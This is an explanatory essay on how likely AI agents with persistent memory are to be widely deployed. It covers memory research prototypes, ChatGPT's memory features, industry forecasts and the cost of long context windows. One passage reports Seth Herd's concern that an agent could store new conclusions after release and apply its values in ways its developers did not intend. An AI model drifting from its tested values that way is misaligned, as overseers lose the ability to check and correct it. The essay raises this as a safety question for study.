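# AI agents with persistent memory: how likely wide deployment is and why researchers work on memory

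## The forecast and what counts as memory

In January 2025, Chad DeChant, a computer scientist then at Columbia University, forecast in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that AI models with memory would soon be widespread. He was thinking mainly of agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal, for instance by using a browser or editing files. Memory here means persistent memory, which is information that a system keeps from one session (one conversation, or one run of a task) and that can change what it does in a later one. Most AI models at the time kept almost no such information.

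The forecast takes up two sentences in the abstract of a paper that otherwise deals with safety risks and four principles for limiting them. Researchers, DeChant writes, have begun to direct more attention to memory, and so models with the ability will probably become "widespread in the near future". As an argument this has one premise, that research attention is growing, and one conclusion, that deployment will follow soon. The premise does not reach the conclusion by itself. Several other things have to be true, and the abstract leaves them unstated:

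- The research has to work. DeChant concedes that most models with anything like a memory of events used simple methods, which did not stretch to long, realistic periods of time.
- Running the memory has to be affordable, for every user and every session, outside the laboratory.
- Companies have to want to sell it.
- Users have to accept it. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a news item on OpenAI's chatbot, warned that not everyone is ready for a chatbot that never forgets.
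- No law and no security failure may stop it.

DeChant doesn't defend any of these directly, but the paper contains a reason to believe some of them. Earlier agents acted briefly in narrow settings and had little need to recall past events. Newer agents act for longer, and a record of what they did could help them plan, solve problems and learn. DeChant infers from this usefulness that research interest will grow.

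If memory is useful, that usefulness attracts both researchers and customers, so a rise in the number of papers is more a result of demand than a cause of deployment. The number of papers is then only weak evidence for the forecast, since many researchers also work on subjects that nobody manages to turn into a product. Seth Herd argued more directly from usefulness in his April 2025 essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (LLM stands for large language model, AGI for artificial general intelligence). He reasoned that an agent that has worked something out once should not have to repeat the computation, and that even a limited record of a user's preferences would have economic value.

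### Why a language model keeps nothing between sessions

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed after release, so nothing a user types changes them. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, according to an explainer from the University of New Mexico. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at a time.

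*How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a beginners' lesson from Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts the context window of the company's current flagship models at up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Claude can draw only on its weights and the text in that window to answer.

Even within a single conversation, the model's apparent memory comes from the software around it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their own software to Claude, describes the connection as stateless by default, so the program sends the whole conversation again with each new message. When the user sends a tenth message, the model processes the previous nine and its own nine replies again. A new chat starts with an empty list of messages, and the model's weights haven't changed since release, so neither contains anything from yesterday's conversation.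 A beta feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers so that the program doesn't have to resend it, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

When a long conversation reaches the limit of the context window, the usual remedy is compaction. The program has the model summarize everything so far, then replaces the full history with the summary. This lets the session go on for longer, but it carries nothing into the next one.

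Something outside the model has to carry information from one chat to the next. Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Tuesday that they are vegetarian. The program around the model saves the line "The user is vegetarian" under the user's account. On Thursday the user opens a new chat and asks for dinner ideas. The program adds the saved line to the context window along with the question, usually out of the user's sight, and the model suggests a bean stew. The model's weights haven't changed since Tuesday, and if the user had deleted the line on Wednesday, the model might well have suggested a dish with meat. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes a similar test of whether ChatGPT gives a vegetarian user vegetarian meal suggestions.

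Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the research, write these steps as three operations on a memory store M:

- Formation takes what has just happened, φ, and picks out what may be worth keeping: M_form = F(M, φ).
- Evolution fits the new material into the store, merging duplicates, settling conflicts and throwing out what has little use: M_new = E(M_form).
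- Retrieval takes what the agent observes now, o, and its task, Q, and returns the part of the store that bears on them: m = R(M, o, Q).

The agent then chooses its action as a = π(o, m, Q), where π is its policy, the rule that maps these inputs to an action. In the example, formation produced the line about the diet and retrieval found it on Thursday. Evolution would be needed if the user said in the spring that they had started eating fish. A model without memory is the special case in which m is always empty.

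Each operation can go wrong, and formation takes more judgment than it seems to. An Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and the chatbot has kept a record ever since that the reporter dislikes lentils. That guess happened to be fair, but the same process could just as easily turn a request made for a dinner guest into a permanent fact about the host.

### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

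The word "episodic" in DeChant's title comes from psychology. In a 1972 book chapter, Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, the memory of personal events and how they relate in time and space, from semantic memory, the organised knowledge of words, concepts and the relations among them. In DeChant's example, recalling a trip to Paris uses episodic memory, and recalling that Paris is the capital of France uses semantic memory. Psychologists often add procedural memory, the memory of how to do things such as ride a bicycle. These categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Tulving offered the original split as a "pretheoretical" first step, as the review *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* points out, and it became an established part of memory science only later.

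AI researchers borrowed the vocabulary. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for describing agents built on language models, calls records of an agent's earlier decisions episodic memory and its stored knowledge of the world semantic memory. It divides procedural memory into an implicit form, held in the model's weights, and an explicit form, written in the program code that runs the agent. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) still sorts the field into these categories, although Hu and colleagues complain that such terms have multiplied until papers on "agent memory" may have little in common.

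DeChant meant episodic memory, which requires a model to form and retrieve memories of events that happen after its deployment, "not merely newly acquired facts". DeChant uses a test from animal research that requires only that a creature combine what happened, where and when. This avoids the objection a philosopher might raise that no machine can have episodic memory. Tulving described remembering as mental time travel, with a conscious sense of having been there, and some psychologists deny that even animals can do it. Scrub jays pass the simpler test, at least in their behaviour. In one experiment they acted as if they remembered which food they had hidden, where, and how long ago. An AI agent could pass in the same way if it kept a dated log of its actions and consulted it before acting again.

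By this standard, the saved line about the vegetarian user is a fact, not an episodic memory. DeChant calls this type of fact personal semantic memory and gives the example of knowing the city where one was born. But the forecast follows a sentence about "memory abilities in AI models" in general, so someone who read only the abstract would count a chatbot that remembers diets. Both readings have some support. Counting any kind of memory makes the forecast easy to satisfy, while counting only episodic memory fits the paper's own definition.

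### What the word covers in products and research

The psychological terms do not map neatly onto the systems that people build, so it helps to sort the systems by what they keep and where. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, counts a system as persistent if it keeps its identity across sessions, owns lasting information that it can change, and uses that information when it acts later. Information that a system writes but never reads again does not qualify. Neither does a model that receives a long history in a single request, because the history vanishes when the request ends, or a program that looks up passages in a fixed library of documents, because it adds nothing from its own experience.

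Within that boundary, assistant memory consists of facts and preferences about a user, such as the vegetarian's saved line, kept outside the model's weights. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* lists a name, a favourite colour and dietary preferences as typical contents. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats that the user never asked it to save. This is closer to episodic memory, since a past chat is an event the system took part in.

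Agent memory is a record that an agent keeps of its own tasks, mistakes and methods and reuses when it acts. It is also stored outside the weights. Ding and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions across weeks. Such an agent might run a project's tests, fail because the project needs an unusual command, find the right one, and write itself a note. The following week it reads the note and gets the command right on the first attempt. The notes can be plain text files, such as the CLAUDE.md files that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads from a project's folders. Agent memory is the kind closest to what DeChant described, provided that the notes record events and not only rules.

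Weight learning, which researchers usually call continual learning, updates a released model's weights based on what it encounters in use. For example, a company might adjust its support chatbot's weights each night on that day's solved cases, so that the next morning the chatbot can explain a newly discovered fault without a note in its context window. Training the next model on collected chats is ordinary product development and does not by itself count as weight learning. OpenAI, for instance, may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when the user leaves a setting on, according to its *Memory in ChatGPT*. Weight learning also differs from the other two in how reliably information can be removed. A user can delete a saved line, but methods for removing information from a model's weights were not yet reliable, according to DeChant.

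### What would count as widespread, and by when

DeChant posted the paper on 20 January 2025 and did not say how long "the near future" was. About two years is a fair reading, which sets the deadline in January 2027. If the period were ten years, the forecast would be almost certain to come true.

"Widespread" can refer to the number of people whose product offers memory by default, the number who have it switched on, or the number who use it at least weekly. Each number is smaller than the one before, so a figure for one cannot stand in for another. OpenAI's help page shows why the counts differ. The available features vary by plan and region, a user can turn memory off or open a temporary chat that creates no memories, and in ChatGPT for Healthcare the newer version of memory stays off until an administrator makes it available. Even when memory is on, ChatGPT looks for stored context only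 when that seems likely to improve the response. Counting is more complicated for agent memory because the user is often a company or a programming team.

Whether the forecast is right depends heavily on these choices. Assistant memory already existed when DeChant wrote. OpenAI announced it in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), eleven months before the forecast, and launched it that April, so the only open question about this kind of memory was how far it would spread. Weight learning is at the other extreme, and the number of ChatGPT users with saved preferences is not evidence about whether it will be widely deployed.

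The unstated premises also matter more for some kinds of memory than for others. Giving the model back a line about someone's diet takes a few tokens. An agent's notes on months of work need sorting and checking before they are useful, and learning in the weights could mean training, and perhaps storing, a separate version of the model for each customer.

The forecast's premise and conclusion may also concern different kinds of memory. Hu and colleagues report "unprecedented attention" to agent memory, while OpenAI was selling assistant memory. If chatbots that remember users' diets become universal while agents still discard their own experience, DeChant's forecast will have come true for reasons that have little to do with the research it cites. DeChant seems to hold to the narrow reading. In February 2026, *Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks* (DeChant, 2026) still described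 episodic memory as conspicuously absent from current agents, ten months after ChatGPT had begun to draw on its users' past conversations.

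## Up to early 2025: research prototypes, first products and first forecasts

Before 2023, most AI agents had little to remember because, as DeChant noted, their tasks were short and involved few actions. Some older agents kept long-term memories. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes characters in combat games that matched what they perceived against hand-written procedures, and so could do only what their programmers had foreseen.

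Language models loosened that restriction, because a model can suggest a next step in almost any situation described to it in words. But each suggestion depended only on the description. When Park and colleagues gave a model a character's background and the time of day and asked what he should do, it suggested lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one o'clock.

### Generative Agents

Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google built a simulated town with 25 characters and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to generate what each character did and said. Each character had a memory stream, a list of dated sentences in plain English, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The program added a sentence for each thing the character did or saw.

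The list soon outgrows the context window, and summarizing it doesn't help much. Working from a summary of everything that had happened to Isabella, a café worker, the model answered a question about her passions with talk of event collaborations and cleanliness. So the program picks out a few sentences each time the character has to act. It gives every sentence a score:

score = α_recency · recency + α_importance · importance + α_relevance · relevance

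Recency starts at 1 and falls by half a percent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the sentence. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the sentence enters the list. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8. For relevance, the model converts the sentence and the current situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings, and the program measures how similar those directions are. The program then rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 and adds the three together, weighting them equally because every α is 1.

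Suppose someone asks Isabella about the Valentine's Day party she is planning, and her stream holds only three sentences. The figures below are invented. Each cell gives the raw value, then the rescaled one.

| Sentence in the stream | Last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 hour ago | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
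| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 6 hours ago | 0.970 → 0.77 | 3 → 0.20 | 0.35 → 0.25 | 1.22 |
| Isabella and Maria are discussing the party | 24 hours ago | 0.887 → 0.00 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.00 |

To rescale a value, the program subtracts the lowest value in the column and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest values. Maria's chemistry test gets (0.970 − 0.887) / (0.995 − 0.887) = 0.77 for recency. The conversation about the party scores highest by a wide margin, although it is the oldest of the three. If the context window had room for only two sentences, the program would leave out the one about the refrigerator. The method is crude because it rescales a day-old memory's recency to zero when nothing in the list is older, even though its raw recency is still 89%. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate memory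 systems, most retrieval-based memory systems still use this score.

A list of observations contains no conclusions. When asked which acquaintance a student named Klaus would like to spend an hour with, the model chose a dormitory neighbour he often passed in the corridor. Park and colleagues therefore added a step they call reflection. Once the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program shows the model the latest 100 sentences and asks for three questions they could answer. It then retrieves the memories relevant to each question, asks the model for conclusions, and stores those in the stream alongside the observations. With reflections available, the model chose Maria, who shares Klaus's interest in research. The characters' daily plans also go into the stream, which stopped the repeated lunches.

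To find out how much each part contributed, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two days of game time and then repeated the interviews with parts of the memory switched off. A hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were. TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, turned the rankings into scores:

- 29.89 for the full system
- 26.88 without reflections
- 25.64 without reflections or plans
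- 22.95 for people hired online to answer in the character's voice
- 21.21 without any access to the memory stream

Adding plain observations alone raised the score from 21.21 to 25.64, about half of the gap between the worst and best versions, so even a simple log helped considerably. The human score is a weaker benchmark than it looks, because Park and colleagues did not intend it to represent expert performance and it did not differ significantly from the score of the version without memory. The evaluators also judged believability, which is easier to achieve than accuracy.

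Memory carried information from one encounter to the next. At the start only Isabella knew about her party, and two days later twelve other characters did. Park and colleagues checked each one's memory stream and found the conversation in which the character had heard about it. Five of the twelve came to the party. But retrieval sometimes failed. In one answer, Tom said he planned to discuss the local election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there was a party, because the program had retrieved one memory and missed the other. Finding the right entries became harder as the streams grew.

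Simulating two days also took several days of computing and thousands of dollars, or at least $40 per character per day for everything the model did. DeChant nevertheless considered this town the existing work closest to what he meant by memory in an agent.

### MemGPT

In Smallville, Park and colleagues' town, a fixed formula determines what the model reads. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) let the model choose in *MemGPT*, their response to the small context windows of the time. They estimated that GPT-4 could hold about 140 chat messages when it came out, and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, about 60.

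MemGPT adapts a solution from operating systems. A computer can work with more data than fits in its fast main memory because it keeps the rest on disk and fetches pieces when a program needs them. MemGPT treats the context window as the main memory and a set of databases as the disk. The window contains fixed instructions on how to use the memory, a small notepad for key facts about the user, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the window, recall storage holds every message so far, and archival storage holds any other text the model saves. The model moves text between these places by writing commands that the surrounding program carries out.

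With GPT-4's original window of 8,192 tokens, a long conversation would go like this:

1. Each new message joins the queue, and the program saves a copy in recall storage.
2. When the window is 70% full, at about 5,700 tokens, the program inserts a warning. The model can now copy anything it will need later to the notepad or to archival storage.
3. When the window is full, the program removes a batch of messages, for example half a window's worth, and puts a summary in their place. The new summary also absorbs the previous one.
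4. If the user later mentions something that has left the window, the model issues a search command, reads the results a page at a time, and can search again before it replies.

The third step is ordinary compaction, except that MemGPT keeps the original messages in recall storage, so it can still retrieve details that the summary left out.

Packer and colleagues tested this with conversations spread over five sessions of roughly a dozen messages each. In a sixth session, they asked a question about something from the earlier ones, and a language model judged whether the answer agreed with the correct one. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly with a summary of the five sessions and 92.5% with MemGPT.

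The comparison makes MemGPT look somewhat better than it should. At the paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five sessions total about 3,000 tokens, which could have fit in GPT-4's context window. The experiment is good evidence that summaries lose the details people later ask about, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a history is too long for the window, the problem Packer and colleagues set out to solve.

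Results also depended on the model, as GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 38.7% to 66.9% with the same memory. When a system relies on the model to manage its own notes, its performance depends on how well the model does so. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), an overview of such systems, identifies this dependence as the main weakness of the design. If the model fetches the wrong text, it wastes space in the window, and if it archives text too readily, it may have no sign that an important fact exists to search for.

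MemGPT later became a commercial platform named Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), and other research systems, such as MemoryOS, have taken the comparison with operating systems further.

### ChatGPT's saved memories, 2024

The first memory feature to reach a mass audience, ChatGPT's, was simpler than either prototype. OpenAI tested it on a small share of users before launching it in April 2024, and by 5 September had made it available on the Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans.

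The mechanism was the same as in the example of the vegetarian user. OpenAI's instructions to the model, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, describe a tool named "bio" for writing the notes. They don't mention ranking or search, which are hardly necessary for a list of a few dozen short notes.

Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. OpenAI's announcement gave the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a birthday card design with a jellyfish in a party hat. But in 2026, OpenAI wrote that the system had relied on clear cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The company compared using the feature to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

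The notes also became outdated. ChatGPT wrote them only during conversations, so no process corrected the entry about Singapore after the trip. In OpenAI's example, a user who is back home asks for a takeaway that is still open, and the chatbot suggests all-night restaurants in Singapore. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the product had formation and retrieval but left most of the evolution to its users, who could open the list and delete entries. Deleting the chat that mentioned a fact did not delete the memory of it.

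A feature that kept so few notes and maintained them so little could be offered to a very large number of people without changing much for them. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, commented on Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that the saved facts had "never made much of a difference". That is one heavy user's impression, but OpenAI's own retrospective is nearly as critical.

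### The change of April 2025

On 10 April 2025, less than three months after DeChant's forecast, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved list. The feature relied on a first version of consolidation, a background process that reviews past sessions and rewrites what the system has stored. OpenAI calls this process "dreaming". Users no longer had to say "remember this", because the process could pick up facts mentioned naturally in a chat. It supplemented the saved list, but OpenAI later conceded that it had never been good enough to replace the list.

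Plus and Pro subscribers got the change first. AiNews' *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Memory for More Personalized Conversations* reported that the launch left out the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, where OpenAI said it needed further regulatory reviews. Free users received a lighter version on 3 June that provides only short-term continuity.

OpenAI didn't explain the technique in detail at the time, and some users wondered whether it was retraining a copy of the model for each of them. Gwern concluded that it wasn't, because ChatGPT's answers either used a detail from another session or didn't, and they seemed to draw on only a few sessions at once. Searching through old chats produces that pattern, whereas changes to the weights ought to leave vaguer traces of many conversations. Another commenter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, argued that OpenAI saves money by sending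 each request to whichever machine is idle, which it couldn't do if every user's version of the model had to stay on the machine where it was trained. These are inferences from outside the company, but OpenAI's later account of a background process fits them. Gwern still saw no large benefit once the novelty of asking ChatGPT to describe its user had worn off.

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Windows laptops that would remember everything a user did on them (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft’s new AI-enabled laptops will have a ‘photographic memory’*, Associated Press). But the new version of its Copilot chatbot, released in October 2024, retained nothing from one session to the next, GeekWire reported that week. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, got a memory feature similar to ChatGPT's a few days after the April 2025 change, according to Lacort's *ChatGPT Used to Be a Tool*. Brodsky's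 undated article for IBM, *When AI remembers everything*, lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies pursuing similar capabilities.

### Forecasts from industry and from safety researchers

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI division, made the boldest forecasts, at least three of them around the time of the Copilot release.

On 2 October 2024 he told an audience in Seattle that AIs would have "very, very good memory" within 18 months, that is, by April 2026. According to the transcript, Madrona's *IA Summit 2024 Fireside Chat*, he expected this because many people were trying different approaches to the problem and models were already good at finding passages in arbitrary documents. He also thought a system could send each task to the right specialized part, and so wouldn't need an ever larger context window.

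Later that month he shortened the deadline. "2025 memory is done, permanent memory", he said in a conversation recorded in Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?* He argued that Copilot could already retrieve news from the web accurately within 15 minutes of publication, and that personal memory meant doing the same for a user's own documents, email and calendar. He added that people found it frustrating to have a good conversation with a chatbot and then have to start again when they returned. His reasoning has a gap, because web search uses pages that other people have written and publishers keep up to date, while a memory system has to decide for itself what to write down and when it has stopped being true. ChatGPT failed to do this with its notes about Singapore.

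The most widely repeated version is that AI would have "near-infinite" memory in 2025. Fanatical Futurist (2025) traces it to an interview with the Indian publication Times Techies, in which Suleyman said that Microsoft had prototypes with this ability. The interview seems to date from his first visit to India as head of Microsoft AI, which Abrar and Shinde (2024) covered in *India is one of our fastest growing markets*. The claim rested on unreleased prototypes, so nobody outside Microsoft could check it.

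Suleyman expected memory to arrive "way before actions". He thought agents that could reliably book, buy and plan were still a few years away, because demonstrations worked half the time and needed to work 99% of the time. His forecasts were about an assistant that knows its user, so they have little bearing on agents that learn from their own work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described lifelong memory as a goal but gave no date for it. In his post on the April 2025 change to ChatGPT's memory, which TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces, he looked forward to AI systems "that get to know you over your life". At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia later that year, he imagined a model with every conversation, book and email from a person's life in its context window. "And your life just keeps appending to the context", he said, as quoted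 in BusinessGhana's *Sam Altman’s goal for ChatGPT to remember your whole life*. Altman could see how people used ChatGPT, and he mentioned students who treated it as an operating system, with files and data sources attached to it. Such heavy use is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that a model can read a lifetime of text at an affordable cost.

In a post of 4 April 2025, Seth Herd compared a language model to an office worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns which errors keep coming back. Supervising such a worker would be maddening, because every exception has to go into the instructions. Herd expected companies to build agents that learned on the job, because such agents would have a large economic advantage. He thought developers could already do this without a breakthrough, by summarizing the state of a task, searching a database of past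 inputs and outputs, or training the model further on what it had learned.

Yet Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Developers still decided what their agents should learn, which he blamed on the agents' general incompetence rather than on their memory systems. MemGPT's weaker results with GPT-3.5 Turbo are consistent with his explanation. If he was right, agents' memory would improve as models improved, even without much progress in memory research.

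Herd's main concern was alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Developers test a model before release, but an agent with memory can acquire new beliefs afterwards. In one of his examples, an agent that values being helpful and harmless to people concludes that some AIs count as people, and stores that conclusion. Its values have not changed, but it now applies them very differently. He doubted that developers could block this kind of learning without also blocking the learning that makes memory useful.

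### Episodic memory as "the missing piece"

On stage in Seattle, Suleyman called memory "the missing piece". Four months later, Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same phrase in the full title of their paper, *Position*. They argue that agents will not work well over long periods until they have episodic memory, and that nobody had yet built it. They define episodic memory by five properties and compare these with what existing methods offer. The table gives their verdicts on three common methods.

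| Property | What it requires of an agent | Context window | Searchable database | Further training of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | It can recall something after any amount of further text | no | yes | yes |
| Explicit reasoning | It can answer questions about a memory and reason with it | yes | yes | yes |
| Single-shot learning | One occurrence is enough to form a memory | yes | unclear | no |
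| Instance-specific memories | It keeps the details of one particular event | yes | unclear | no |
| Contextual memories | It keeps when, where and why the event happened | yes | no | no |

The context window has everything an agent's memory needs except permanence. A database can keep text indefinitely, but it typically stores passages with little information about how the agent obtained them. Further training needs many examples, but some events in an agent's work happen only once.

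Pink and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps to develop Linux, an operating system with decades of history and more than 40 million lines of code. To be useful, the agent would have to process each new piece of text with the same amount of computation, however long its history, and its performance should improve over time, or at least not decline. They consider these conditions necessary for agents to be widely adopted in many long-term settings. If so, the spread of long-running agents depends on whether the research succeeds, which DeChant assumed in the forecast.

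Their remedy combines the three methods. An agent would save episodes from its context window to an outside store, fetch them when they become relevant, and periodically train what it has learned from them into its weights. The design is based on a theory of the brain in which one system records single events quickly and another slowly absorbs general knowledge from them. How to train the weights without destroying what the model already knows is one of six research questions they leave open.

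They consider two objections. The first is that context windows might grow until they can hold everything, as Altman later described. Pink and colleagues reply that this would either cost too much or require compression that may lose important details. DeChant adds that an agent would have to reprocess its entire history at every step, and that models tended to perform worse on very long inputs. These replies seem right for an agent that runs for years, but much less so for one that runs for a week.

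The other objection is that a well-organized database might be enough. Their answer to this one is weaker. They point to storage costs and the need for a way to forget, but text is cheap to store, and a rule for discarding old notes is much easier to build than a safe way to update the weights. Someone who needed a product within two years would have had good reason to start with the database.

### What a careful forecaster could have known in January 2025

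Herd's post, the paper by Pink and colleagues, and ChatGPT's use of past conversations all came after DeChant's forecast. Less evidence was available on 20 January 2025, but it was already enough to distinguish the kinds of memory quite well.

Assistant memory was on sale, and it had been available to ChatGPT's free users for more than four months. It was almost certain to become widespread, since that required only that OpenAI keep the feature and that competitors copy it, and Suleyman had already said publicly that Microsoft was working on it. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many people had memory switched on or benefited from it, because the company's announcements gave dates and plans but no figures on use.

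Wide deployment of agents with memory was harder to predict. Two research groups had published working systems with their code, and MemGPT's results had improved sharply with a stronger model, which was encouraging because models were improving quickly. But the demonstrations covered only two days in a simulated town and conversations of about 60 messages. Agents also had to become reliable before they would have months of work to remember, and even Suleyman, who was not a pessimist, thought that was a few years away. A roughly 50% chance of wide deployment by January 2027 would have been a defensible estimate.

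For weight learning there was almost nothing to go on, since both prototypes and ChatGPT's saved memories left the weights alone.

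## 2025: longer tasks create a technical need for memory

DeChant expected agents to need memory because they would act for longer. Two months after the forecast, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a way to measure how long a task a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

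### METR's time horizons

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. One takes three seconds and consists of picking the shell script, a type of small program, out of four file names. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results. It has this form:

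p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, h was about 50 minutes. Horizons for 80% success were roughly five times shorter, so this model's would be about ten minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.86. On that curve, the model has about a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

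The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. Instead, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

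The two figures come from different tasks, so they are only loosely comparable, and estimates for such long tasks are imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) roughly doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more. By May there were again too few long tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

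Everyday work is also harder for agents than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that METR's trend greatly overstates the length of task that agents can handle in practice, and that the gap is growing.

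Naam has a point about the level, but OpenAI's figures at least doubled in seven months, so agents are taking on longer work by either measure. Lack of memory is at most one cause of the failures. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models, and OpenAI's breakdown doesn't isolate memory as the reason.

### Why long tasks fill a context window

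A horizon of 27 hours describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, according to METR. The context window still limits the amount of text, however quickly the agent gets through it.

That text accumulates quickly. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide from Anthropic for developers, gives the example of an agent that compares eight organisms used in research on ageing. The agent reads one review document of about 41,000 tokens for each organism, or 329,000 tokens in total. A 200,000-token window would overflow during the fifth document. The million-token windows of Anthropic's current flagship models would hold about 24 such documents, with almost no room for anything else.

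Agents that write software have the same problem, because each file they open and each test they run adds text to the context window. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Anthropic's Katelyn Lesse described how an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill its window with files it read much earlier and no longer needs.

An easy solution for some jobs is to divide the work among many short sessions, but METR doesn't count those jobs as long. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent on such a task needs a record of its own earlier attempts, which is close to what DeChant means by episodic memory.

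But the agent needs that record only until the task ends. METR's tasks are self-contained by design, so the growth in time horizons is evidence that agents must keep track of more within one run, but weaker evidence that they need persistent memory.

In a smaller experiment more relevant to that question, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. They use the word "context" for what experienced staff know and a newcomer doesn't, such as how earlier bugs in the same program arose. Some of the gap may come from differences in skill, and the experiment was small. Even so, an agent without persistent memory, like an outside contractor, lacks this context every time it starts work, however often it has worked on the same program.

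### What rereading costs

A window large enough for the whole task would still leave the problem of cost, because the model processes everything in its window again at each step. Consider an invented agent that takes 1,000 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its history at each one. At step k it reads 2,000 × k tokens, so over the whole task it reads:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 2,000 × 500,500 ≈ 1 billion tokens

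The final history is 2 million tokens long, so the model reads each token about 500 times on average. If the agent instead keeps its window at 25,000 tokens of notes and recent text, it reads 25,000 × 1,000 = 25 million tokens, one fortieth as much.

This overstates the price difference. With prompt caching, a provider can save the results of processing a text and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, the version with the full history costs as much as about 102 million new tokens. Its 2 million new tokens are charged at full price, and its 999 million reused tokens cost as much as 99.9 million new ones.

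The short window also gets a discount, but its size depends on how the agent edits the window. In the best case, 23,000 of the 25,000 tokens at each step are the same as before, and the total is equivalent to 4.3 million full-price tokens. In the worst case, the agent changes something near the beginning at every step, so everything after the change counts as new and the total stays at 25 million. The table converts these totals to dollars at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens.

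| | Full history | 25,000 tokens of notes and recent text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 1 billion | 25 million | 40 |
| Cost without a discount | about $3,000 | $75 | 40 |
| Cost with reused text at a tenth of the price | about $306 | $13 to $75 | 4 to 24 |

The discount cuts the cost of the full history by about nine tenths, but doubling the number of steps in a task still roughly quadruples that cost, while it only doubles the cost with the short window.

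The example leaves out several costs. It doesn't count the text the agent writes, which providers usually charge more for than the text it reads. Writing notes and summaries takes extra calls to the model, and if the notes omit something important, the agent may have to repeat hours of work. Providers may also charge extra to save text for reuse, and they delete it after a while. Most of these omissions make the short window look better than it is. But the version with the full history couldn't finish with a million-token window, because the window would be full at step 500.

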